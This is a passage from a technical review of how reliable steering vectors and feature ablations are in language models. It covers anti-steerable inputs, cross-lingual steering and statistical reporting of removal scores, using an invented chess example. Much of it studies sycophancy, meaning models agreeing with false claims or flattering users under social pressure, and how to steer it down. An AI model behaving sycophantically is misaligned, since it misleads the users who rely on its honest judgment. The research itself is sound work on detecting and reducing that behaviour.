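Some inputs may be anti-steerable because the training prompts brought out the behaviour poorly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind, with the same Llama model. It varied which of three additions the training prompts contained: an appended answer, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and five example answers. It tested seven of the eight combinations, leaving out the one with no additions because the two texts in a pair would be identical. Each vector came from 250 training samples. The 500 test prompts always had the same format.

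All seven prompt types produced a positive average effect, and none was clearly better than the others. About a third of the test inputs were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun reports that 29–43% of all inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the prompt type. On the six datasets that were easiest to steer, the range was 9.5–22.5%. On the six hardest, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

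The amount of training data is unlikely to be the cause. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

Vectors built from different prompt types for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations across datasets above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Correlations across individual inputs were much more mixed, and some were negative for the vectors built with example answers. So a behaviour that is hard to steer stays hard when researchers rebuild the vector, but different inputs may fail. Researchers therefore need to identify the anti-steerable inputs again whenever they change the vector.

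### Predicting which behaviours will follow a vector

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering works on a dataset. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between v and each difference aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻. If these differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well.

The other is how well v separates the activations with and without the behaviour. After projecting all activations onto the line along v, they calculated the discriminability index:

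d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances).

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of both measures were associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

A researcher can compute both measures before steering anything, but they describe a dataset as a whole and don't identify the inputs that will fail. Using them to compare vectors built in different ways may also be misleading. In Braun's thesis, adding instructions or examples to the training prompts increased directional agreement without making steering more reliable. This is probably because the same instruction adds a similar difference to every pair, whatever the question is about.

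The model can still distinguish the two groups when d′ is low. For one dataset that was hard to steer, the groups overlapped along v, the difference of their averages, but Braun could separate them completely along a direction chosen by a classifier.

Bas and Novak (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonating Marie Curie, and found almost no correlation between how well separated the training examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong linear relationship but not a weak one.

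The two studies measured different things:

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Distance between averages, divided by the spread | Distance between averages only |
| Success | Change in m compared with the unsteered model | A judge model's score for the trait in free text |
| Strength of steering | Mostly 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Behaviours | 36, with two-option questions | 50, with open prompts |

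Perhaps most importantly, Bas and Novak do not divide the distance by the spread. Their measure therefore gives the two groups in the example above the same separation, although one has a d′ of 4 and the other a d′ of 1. Their paper also describes the distance both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which one failed to predict success.

The outcome differs too, since a high trait score can partly reflect how often the model showed the trait before steering. Bas and Novak also found that as steering gets stronger, the score rises and then falls, while the text becomes steadily less coherent. If a larger distance between the averages makes the vector longer, the same multiplier steers the model more strongly and may push it past the peak. A linear correlation could miss this relationship. The findings are therefore compatible, and d′ has not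 been tested as a predictor for Bas and Novak's open prompts.

In Bas and Novak's data, the effect of steering depended on the type of behaviour. For personality traits, steering reached an average score of 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for asking the same model to adopt the trait. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and asking scored 89.1. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the biographical knowledge needed to impersonate someone.

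### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy shows why researchers should also look for subtypes within one behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues built separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise, using simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer. They then measured how much each vector changed its target behaviour and the other two.

| Model | Vector | Change in target (points) | Largest change in another behaviour (points) |
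|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

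These are averages over all layers, including many where steering did little. The choice of layer matters because the main directions for the two kinds of agreement diverge only partway through the network. In Qwen3-30B, their cosine similarity was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, so a vector applied early would probably affect both kinds.

Earlier researchers could reduce "sycophancy" with a single vector even if its subtypes are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result by Nora Belrose. Even when the examples mix several phenomena, the difference of averages overlaps with the linear directions that encode them. A mixed vector can therefore shift several subtypes at once, though by different amounts. An overall sycophancy score would fall, but one couldn't tell from it which subtype had changed.

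The separation was less clear on harder material. On 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the genuine-agreement vector 2.9 times as much. In conversations where the user repeats a false belief over several turns, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, with increases of 0.14 and 0.10. Neither benchmark was designed to elicit praise, so the evidence that praise can be steered separately comes mainly from the simple questions.

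### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophantic agreement may divide further into giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares the two. In the paper's conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position. The user then pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. The model's next reply is sycophantic if it accepts the false claim or adopts the opinion as its own.

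The researchers trained a linear probe on each subtype and tested it on both. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Tested on | Gemma, factual probe | Gemma, opinion probe | Llama, factual probe | Llama, opinion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Like the probes, the steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy transferred well between subtypes in Gemma-3-12B and much less well in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other subtype as on its own. In Llama, their cosine similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. Factual sycophancy was harder to steer, and its rate changed by 22 points with the factual vector and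 11 with the opinion vector.

Whether two kinds of input need separate vectors can therefore depend on the model. A researcher who found that one vector covers both subtypes in Gemma would be wrong to assume the same for Llama.

Baez and colleagues then tried to reduce both subtypes in Llama, either with one vector built from mixed examples or with the two separate vectors, each at its own strength. They excluded settings where too many replies were neither clearly sycophantic nor clearly firm.

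| Lowest rate reached in Llama | Combined vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 11% | 9% |
| Opinion sycophancy | 14% | 7% |

Part of this advantage may come from the search, because two adjustable strengths give many more settings to choose from than one. The search could easily explain the two-point difference in factual sycophancy, but it is less likely to explain the halving of opinion sycophancy. The lowest rates for the two subtypes may also come from different settings, so a single setting might not reach both 9% and 7%. Testing the chosen setting on new conversations would settle both questions.

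### Testing both stances

A vector that reduces agreement with false claims may also reduce agreement with true ones. Luo and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated factual questions with a user who was right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) extended the test to opinions, which have no right answer. For each topic, a user states one position in one conversation and the opposite position in another.

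Testing both positions on a topic helps to distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference, even in the unsteered model. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so it preferred books consistently. Buchan classified a topic as sycophantic only if the model agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time. Seven of the 25 topics met this standard, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee.

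The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones. On the sycophantic topics, the unsteered model agreed with 93% of statements, and steering reduced this by 89%. On correct facts such as the Earth being round, where the baseline was a similar 96%, the reduction was 14%. Over all the correct statements of well-established facts, it was 20%. Random directions produced a much smaller difference between the sycophantic topics and the facts. The vector therefore affected sycophantic agreement far more, but it also made the model less likely to agree with true statements.

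The experiment can't establish whether the vector would stop a model from accepting false claims. The sycophantic topics were nearly all matters of taste, and the unsteered model accepted fewer than 6% of the clearly false statements, which left too little factual sycophancy to test whether steering removes it. The results from Baez and colleagues give reason to test the vector's effect on false claims separately in Llama models.

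Steering also did harm when the prompt elicited almost no sycophancy. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the unsteered model agreed with only 5% of the statements on the sycophantic topics, yet steering reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the casual prompt, the same strength reduced it by only 3%. The size of this difference is uncertain, because each statement had just ten trials, and in another experiment with the casual prompt, agreement with correct facts was only 78% at that strength. Even so, a researcher who tested for side effects only with the prompt that elicits sycophancy could have missed most of the harm.

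These results seem to conflict with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who changed sycophantic agreement with almost no effect on genuine agreement. The way the vectors were built may explain the difference. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, which does not separate the two kinds of agreement. Buchan also steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers represent agreement in general. When Buchan tried the method on Mistral-7B, it lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

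The lower of a topic's two agreement rates without steering predicted fairly well how far the topic responded to the vector. It correlated with the size of the effect at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of this correlation may arise because agreement with a position that the model already rejects can't fall much further. The ethics of zoos was a clear exception. The model agreed with both positions, at 73% and 87%, but steering had an effect of only 24% where the formula predicted 72%.

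### Different kinds of social pressure

People can press a model to agree by flattering it, by claiming that everyone else agrees, or by making disagreement seem rude. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined whether these pressures act through the same activations. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three personas. One persona agreed out of warmth, one flattered to win approval, and one gave in to avoid conflict.

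A judge that saw only the replies identified the persona or control condition with 57.8% accuracy, while linear probes on the activations separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The perfect separation is less surprising given that the system prompts differed. When Jain and colleagues removed the personas and used only the situations, probes still reached 96.7%, though they may have picked up regularities in the situations' wording.

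For each persona, the researchers then found the main directions in which the activations differed from the neutral run. Flattery mostly shifted the activations along the directions for seeking approval, while group pressure shifted them along those for warmth and avoiding conflict. Different parts of the network could also respond to different situations. The attention heads associated with warmth were most active in emotional personal situations, but the corresponding residual stream directions had their largest causal effect under group pressure.

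A vector built from conversations with flattery might therefore work less well against group pressure. Jain and colleagues haven't tested this by steering, and their causal evidence is mixed. Adding the eight main directions for seeking approval to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding behaviour change, but the figure for avoiding conflict was only 40%. Removing a persona's directions from its own run had less than 7% of the possible effect, so the model could evidently produce the behaviour in other ways. Until someone runs the steering test, it is best to treat the type of pressure as a subtype with its own cells. Aamir and Bin Adil's finding that the most effective objection differed between two models also supports this.

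### The language of the vector and the language of the prompt

In tests across languages, the examples used to build the vector are in the source language, and the steered model writes in the target language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured the two roles separately. They built vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm by contrasting figurative sentences with literal image captions. Four models then continued other literal captions with no instruction about style, and a judge model checked whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

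Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, steering with a vector from another language raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The change was a statistically significant gain in 233 combinations, a significant loss in six, and unclear in the other 169, a spread that can't be seen from the average alone. The rate rose most for metaphor and least for sarcasm.

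The next table gives the rates for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the figures of speech.

| Target language | No steering | Vector from the same language | Vectors from other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.2% |

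For English, Spanish and German, vectors from other languages worked better than the language's own vector. The relative steerability is (27.2 − 7.8) / (20.2 − 7.8) ≈ 1.6 for German and about 0.6 for Italian. The ratio means little for Bengali, where even the language's own vector had hardly any effect.

In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors nevertheless raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, while vectors from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. German showed the opposite pattern: its vectors raised the rate in other languages by 6.7 points, while vectors from other languages raised it in German by 19.4. A researcher who built a vector from Bengali examples and tested it only in the other five languages would conclude that it transfers well, but would learn nothing about how Bengali prompts respond to steering.

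When told directly to use figures of speech, Qwen3-8B did so in 20.8% of its Bengali outputs, so the poor steering result in Bengali doesn't seem to come from an inability to write figuratively or from the judge missing the figures of speech. The result also depends on the model. In Ministral-3-8B, vectors from other languages raised the Bengali rate from 8.3% to 13.3%, and Bengali vectors raised it to 20.6%.

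Liu and colleagues tested what the languages' vectors share. For each language, they averaged the other languages' vectors and removed the component along that average from the language's own vector. The average steered at least as well as the language's own vector, while the remainder steered worse. Because the average used no examples from the target language, this is evidence that the steering transfers across languages.

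*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar et al., 2026) tested steering vectors for positive and negative sentiment in 11 languages, including Javanese, Sundanese and Hausa. Most languages have no collections of sentences labelled for sentiment, so the researchers built the vectors from lists of words rated strongly positive or negative. One vector used only English words, and another combined words from all 11 languages. In three small base models, the combined vector worked better for most languages with little or moderate training data, but a vector from one language was sometimes better when the model had specialised in the target language.

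Laurent and colleagues attribute many of the English vector's failures to its length. Activations for low-resource languages occupy a smaller range, so a long vector can overwhelm them and cause "linguistic collapse". Averaging over languages shortens the vector and reduces the problem. When an English vector fails in Javanese, researchers should therefore try it at lower strengths before concluding that the model represents sentiment differently in the two languages.

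The comparison also doesn't isolate transfer between languages, because the combined word list included words from all 11 target languages. Laurent and colleagues chose which layers to steer for each model, language and vector by the success rate after steering, so the reported rates are somewhat optimistic. Leaving Javanese out of the word list, choosing the layers on other languages and then testing in Javanese would show whether the method works for a language that has no word list.

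## Explaining a gap and reporting what is covered

A removal score of 0.60 may mean that an intervention misses part of a cell, or that the test was too small to show whether it does. Researchers need a rule for turning scores into verdicts before they look for the cause of a gap or try to close it.

### Four verdicts

The researcher fixes two numbers before the test: the removal score R that counts as success, and how far above chance the unedited model must score for a cell to be testable. In the invented chess example, these are 0.70 and 0.20. The baseline and the 95% interval for R then determine the verdict:

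- covered, if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold
- not covered, if the whole interval lies below it
- undecided, if the interval extends to both sides of it
- untestable, if the baseline is too close to chance

| Cell (invented example) | R | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules, open, English | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.98 | covered |
| 2. Rules, open, Swahili | 0.60 | 0.41 to 0.79 | undecided |
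| 3. Rules, four options, English | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 | not covered |
| 4. Rules, four options, Swahili | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 | not covered |
| 5. People, open, English | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | covered |
| 6. People, open, Swahili | – | – | untestable |
| 7. People, four options, English | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 | not covered |
| 8. People, four options, Swahili | – | – | untestable |

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same rule for success, passing a claim only if the lower end of the interval reaches a threshold set in advance. It labels every other result "not certified". Splitting those results into "not covered" and "undecided" shows whether the intervention fell short or there was too little data to tell.

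The threshold depends on the purpose and determines how many facts the test needs. With 60 facts and a baseline of 0.70, the lower bound for R can't exceed 0.93, so a researcher who requires 0.95 for dangerous knowledge could never reach the verdict "covered".

The chess results support this claim: "In this model, setting these features to zero removes at least 70% of the above-chance accuracy on open English questions about the rules of chess and about chess players." They contradict the claim the researcher set out to test, which also covered four-option questions and Swahili. They also don't support the claim that the ablation "removes the model's knowledge of chess". The supported claim is about the average in each cell, so the model may still know a few individual facts.

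The researcher chose the two cells in the supported claim after seeing the results, and picking the best of six cells makes ordinary intervals too optimistic. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With six testable cells, each interval then extends 2.64 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The lower ends fall to 0.80 for cell 1 and 0.71 for cell 5, so both cells still pass, though cell 5 only just does.

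Cell 2 needs more facts. With 60, its interval extends 0.19 to each side. About 210 would reduce this to 0.10, which would be barely enough for a verdict if R stayed at 0.60. The researcher should choose the number in advance, because adding a few facts at a time and stopping at the first favourable result makes a lucky pass more likely. Asiaee also describes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. After 1,000 independent tests, the simplest kind is about 2.2 times as wide as a fixed-sample interval. In Asiaee's experiments, a kind that adapts to the data's variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest kind.

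### Finding the cause of a gap

A low R can come from a fault in the test or from a limit of the intervention. The table lists five possible causes, starting with the two that concern the test.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The new wording or translation changed the question | People compare the prompts with the originals | The edited model's right answers are mostly on faulty prompts, and R rises without those prompts |
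| The judge graded wrongly | People label answers from both models in this cell | R is high when calculated from the human labels |
| The researcher tuned the strength on another cell | Repeat the test at several strengths | R passes the threshold at a higher strength |
| The features were silent | Record which features are active | The right answers are mostly on prompts with no active feature, and extra strength changes nothing there |
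| The model uses another route | Remove other components as well | The features are active, but R levels off below the threshold until a second component is removed |

A faulty prompt creates a gap if the edited model can answer it without the knowledge that the researcher tried to remove. For example, the German word for the knight reveals how the piece moves. To check for this, native speakers should look for faults in a mix of prompts that the edited model answered correctly and prompts that it got wrong, without knowing which are which. If faults are equally common in both groups, they are unlikely to explain the gap.

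Grading errors can create a large gap on their own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the true accuracy falls from 0.70 to zero, so that R is 1. The accuracy measured with this judge would fall from 0.72 to 0.30, giving an R of only 0.58. After a successful removal most answers are wrong, so the precision of the corrected score depends mainly on how well the researcher knows the judge's error rate on wrong answers, and people should label many wrong answers to estimate it. In four-option cells, a program can compare the chosen letter with the key, which rules out grading errors as a cause of the gap.

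The human labels must come from the cell in question. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, cites earlier work in which judges often gave middling scores in lower-resource languages. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased when a judge's quality is uneven across the test set, and its method allows for separate error rates in different parts of the data. Setting a minimum standard for the judge beforehand also helps. Luo and colleagues required an F1 score of 0.80, averaged over the answer categories. Their judge reached only 0.56, so they based their main conclusions about free text on human ratings alone.

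The strength of an intervention can vary between prompts even if the operation is the same. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired true statements with false versions that differed in one detail. If a neuron has the activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), with m = (a + a′)/2.

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value a, and −1 if it takes the value a′ that it has on the partner statement. At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting a neuron to zero gives a dose of −0.5 if a = 3 and a′ = −1, but a dose of 2 if a = 1 and a′ = 3, which increases the difference that the researcher wanted to remove. An SAE feature that is active on one prompt and silent on its partner avoids this problem, since zeroing it always gives −1. The dose of a steering vector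 with a fixed length varies, because the same push is larger relative to the gap between a and a′ when that gap is small.

If the features are active and strengthening the intervention doesn't help, the model probably produces the behaviour in another way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect grew and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete and noisy compensation after single attention heads were removed.

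Ahmad and colleagues explain such compensation without any component switching on in response to the damage. In their account, some later components already oppose the signal in the unedited model. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition goes too, so the behaviour weakens less than expected. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component followed a nearly straight line:

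contribution = own part + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 components. It was negative in 52 of these, which opposed the signal, and the other 16 passed it on. A researcher can use the same measurement to tell whether a component responds to the ablated part or is an independent route, because an independent component's contribution stays the same at every dose. Independent routes can matter a great deal. When Ahmad and colleagues gave the one or two most important neurons their partner's values, 43–47% of the models' preference for the right verdict remained. These results come mainly from one task, and from components selected because their weights favour words such as "true" or "false".

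Knowledge erasure offers an example of a second route. Across 18 topics, RMU alone left Gemma with 43.4% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When Suslik and colleagues also edited the token embeddings, accuracy fell to 29.9%. They tuned the combination separately, which may account for part of the improvement.

In the invented chess example, silent features can explain the whole gap in cell 2. In cell 3, the features are active on nearly every prompt and a program grades the answers, so the remaining explanations are that the intervention is too weak or that the model also produces the behaviour by another route. If subtracting twice the features' contribution raised R from 0.20 to 0.26, and subtracting three times the contribution raised it only to 0.27, that would point to another route. Cell 4 probably has both silent features and another route, since its features are silent on 28%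 of prompts and R is lower than those misses alone would explain.

### Closing the gap or narrowing the claim

When features are silent, the natural fix is to widen the data used to find the intervention. In the chess example, the researcher would add Swahili texts about chess to the search. Wider data also helps when the strength was right for one format and too weak for another, provided the researcher tunes on both. But a larger set of features or a stronger edit can do more damage elsewhere, and wider data can't help where the SAE has no suitable feature.

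A second option is to use one intervention per subtype, as with the separate steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama. If all run at once, they may interfere with one another, so the researcher has to test the combination in every cell, including those that one intervention already covered. Applying each intervention only to its own subtype avoids this interference but requires a classifier to recognise the subtype, and every prompt it misclassifies gets the wrong intervention.

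The researcher can also leave the intervention as it is and narrow the claim. This is often best when the model has another route to the behaviour that nobody has found. The published table should still include the failed cells, along with the original claim. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the researcher planned the narrow claim or arrived at it after several failures.

### Why a repaired cell needs new data

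A reserved cell is no longer independent evidence once a researcher has used it to repair the intervention. In the invented chess example, suppose the researcher adds 12 features that are active on the Swahili questions the model still answers, and R in cell 2 rises from 0.60 to 0.88. Some of the new features may be specific to those questions, such as one for the word "knight" in a particular phrase, so R could rise much less on questions about other facts.

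*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this problem for any analysis in which earlier results shape later choices, and offers a procedure for limited reuse. As *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains it, the procedure compares results on the exploratory and reserved data. If they are similar, the researcher learns only the exploratory result. If they differ, the researcher gets a noisy version of the reserved result, which reveals a little about the reserved data. The procedure allows only a limited number of these disclosures. It also can't make a cell usable as reserved data again after the researcher has read its failures one by one.

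The simplest alternative is a new test set for each round of repair. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of independent examples needed for T rounds:

n ≥ T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in each score and δ is the chance that any score exceeds it. For an error of five percentage points and δ = 0.05, one round takes 738 examples and five rounds take about 5,300. This bound is cautious, but it shows why researchers should plan for few rounds.

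In the chess example, testing the repaired cell with 60 new facts about the rules, asked openly in Swahili, would show whether the repair works for that kind of question. Testing a fresh reserved cell in a language that played no part in the repair, such as Hausa, would show whether the larger search found features that work across languages or only extended coverage to Swahili. The new facts are enough for a claim about only English and Swahili, but a claim about languages in general needs the fresh cell, and preferably several.

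New data can change the conclusion even without a repair. Luo and colleagues built new steering vectors to reduce sycophancy from a different collection of factual claims and tested them on 1,024 more items. In Qwen3-14B, the vector still shifted the model's preference towards the truth but didn't reliably improve accuracy. In Gemma-3-27B, it shifted the preference away from the truth.

### What to report

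The following template includes what a reader needs to judge the claim. The entries continue the invented chess example.

| Entry | Chess example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | R of at least 0.70 on open English questions about rules and about people; the original claim also included four options and Swahili |
| Cells | All eight, with 60 facts in five wordings each, baselines, scores after the edit, R, intervals and verdicts |
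| Worst cell and mean | 0.10 (rules, four options, Swahili); mean 0.48 |
| Weights | Equal weights for the six testable cells; the two untestable cells are left out |
| Collateral damage | Draughts questions lost 7 points of accuracy in the format and language of cell 1, and 1 to 3 points in those of cells 2–4; questions about tennis players lost 14 points for cell 5 and 2 for cell 7 |
| Never tested | Other languages, openings, analysis of positions, long conversations, jailbreaks |
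| Model and intervention | Exact model version and numerical precision, SAE, layer, list of features, tokens at which the ablation applies |
| Tuning | 20 settings tried on English questions about other facts; only the Swahili cells were reserved |
| Grading and controls | The judge's error rates per language and model; results for random features |
| Repairs | None; otherwise, the number of rounds and the cells used in each |

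Much of this follows *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. A model card states which uses are intended and which are out of scope. It lists the factors that could affect performance separately from those the developers tested, and explains any difference. The paper's example card for a smile detector breaks the results down by age and gender, and notes that the data had no labels for skin type. In a report on an intervention, the entry "never tested" serves the same purpose as that note.

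Model cards give results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors. The combinations matter because averages over one factor can mislead. In the chess example, the mean R in English is 0.55 for both people and rules. The Swahili cells lower the overall mean for rules to 0.45, but the overall mean for people stays at 0.55 because both of their Swahili cells are untestable. The overall means therefore make the ablation seem to work better for people.

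The choice of weights can change the average even more. If 80% of real questions were open English ones, split evenly between rules and people, and the rest came equally from the other four testable cells, the mean would be 0.76 instead of 0.48. Each mean is correct for its own mix of questions. The worst cell's score is 0.10 under any weights, but the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be somewhat too low, so it should also be reported with its interval.

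Reporting damage for each cell can reveal losses that an average would hide. The ablation covers cell 5, but the 14-point loss on tennis players suggests that some of the chosen features represent sports personalities in general.

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of tests that report results separately for different groups of people. Confirmatory tests check hypotheses stated in advance, while exploratory tests look for problems worth testing later. They consider most well-known tests exploratory, because a confirmatory test has to account for every other factor that could affect the result. The same labels would be useful in a table of cells. In the chess example, the eight planned cells are confirmatory, while a pattern the researcher noticed afterwards, such as worse results for questions about the queen, is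 exploratory.

Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the calculation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks for the exact operation, its settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability papers often report selected examples or tasks on which a method does well. Publishing the whole table makes this kind of selection harder, but researchers can still choose convenient cells for the table. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for model cards, whose value depends on the integrity of the people who write them.

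### Endless subsets and false alarms

No test can show that an intervention works in every subset of prompts, because the number of possible subsets has no limit. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a prompt already give 2²⁰ combinations, over a million, and there are always more properties to add. This is an objection to testing by cell, but it doesn't apply to a scoped claim, which covers only a limited number of specified cells.

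But a model's users won't limit themselves to the tested cells, and a covered cell can still contain a subset that fails. Barocas and colleagues make a similar point about groups of people, which always contain further variation. Researchers can search for such subsets by testing suspicious cases more often than they would occur by chance. Asiaee shows how to do this without distorting the average, by weighting each case by its intended frequency divided by its frequency in the test. In one experiment, the search increased the number of tests needed to confirm a good result from 64 to 131. It also finds only the kinds of failure that a person or program looks for.

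The opposite objection is that many small cells produce false alarms. This is a serious problem if researchers call every cell with R below 0.70 a failure. Suppose the true R is 0.80 in each of 50 cells, with a standard error of 0.20. About 31% of the cells, or some 15, would score below 0.70 by chance. With the interval rule, a cell counts as "not covered" only if it scores below about 0.31, which has a 0.7% chance of happening. However, nearly all the other cells would be undecided. Planning fewer, larger cells gives more answers, but a larger cell can hide more variation.

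Pooling improves estimates for small cells by using information from similar cells. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, studied a medical dataset where a sample of 5,000 patients included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Their regression predicts each group's result from its separate characteristics, such as age and gender, and allows for an effect specific to the combination. A penalty keeps these effects small unless the data support them. The estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and the intervals were up to 20% narrower.

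A simpler method that did about as well in their tests pulls each result towards the overall mean:

pooled R = mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (R − mean),

where σ is the cell's standard error and τ measures how much the true values differ between cells. In another invented example, the mean is 0.80, τ is 0.15, and one cell has a measured R of 0.10. If that cell has 60 facts and a standard error of 0.087, the pooled estimate is about 0.28. If it has only five facts and a standard error of 0.30, the estimate is 0.66.

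Pooling therefore reduces false alarms by giving less weight to unusual results from small cells, but that includes real failures. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but the verdict "covered" should be based on results from the cell's own questions. Herlihy and colleagues also warn against reading wide, overlapping intervals as evidence that all groups do equally well. More questions of the same kind won't help in the untestable cells, because the unedited model has too little knowledge to remove.
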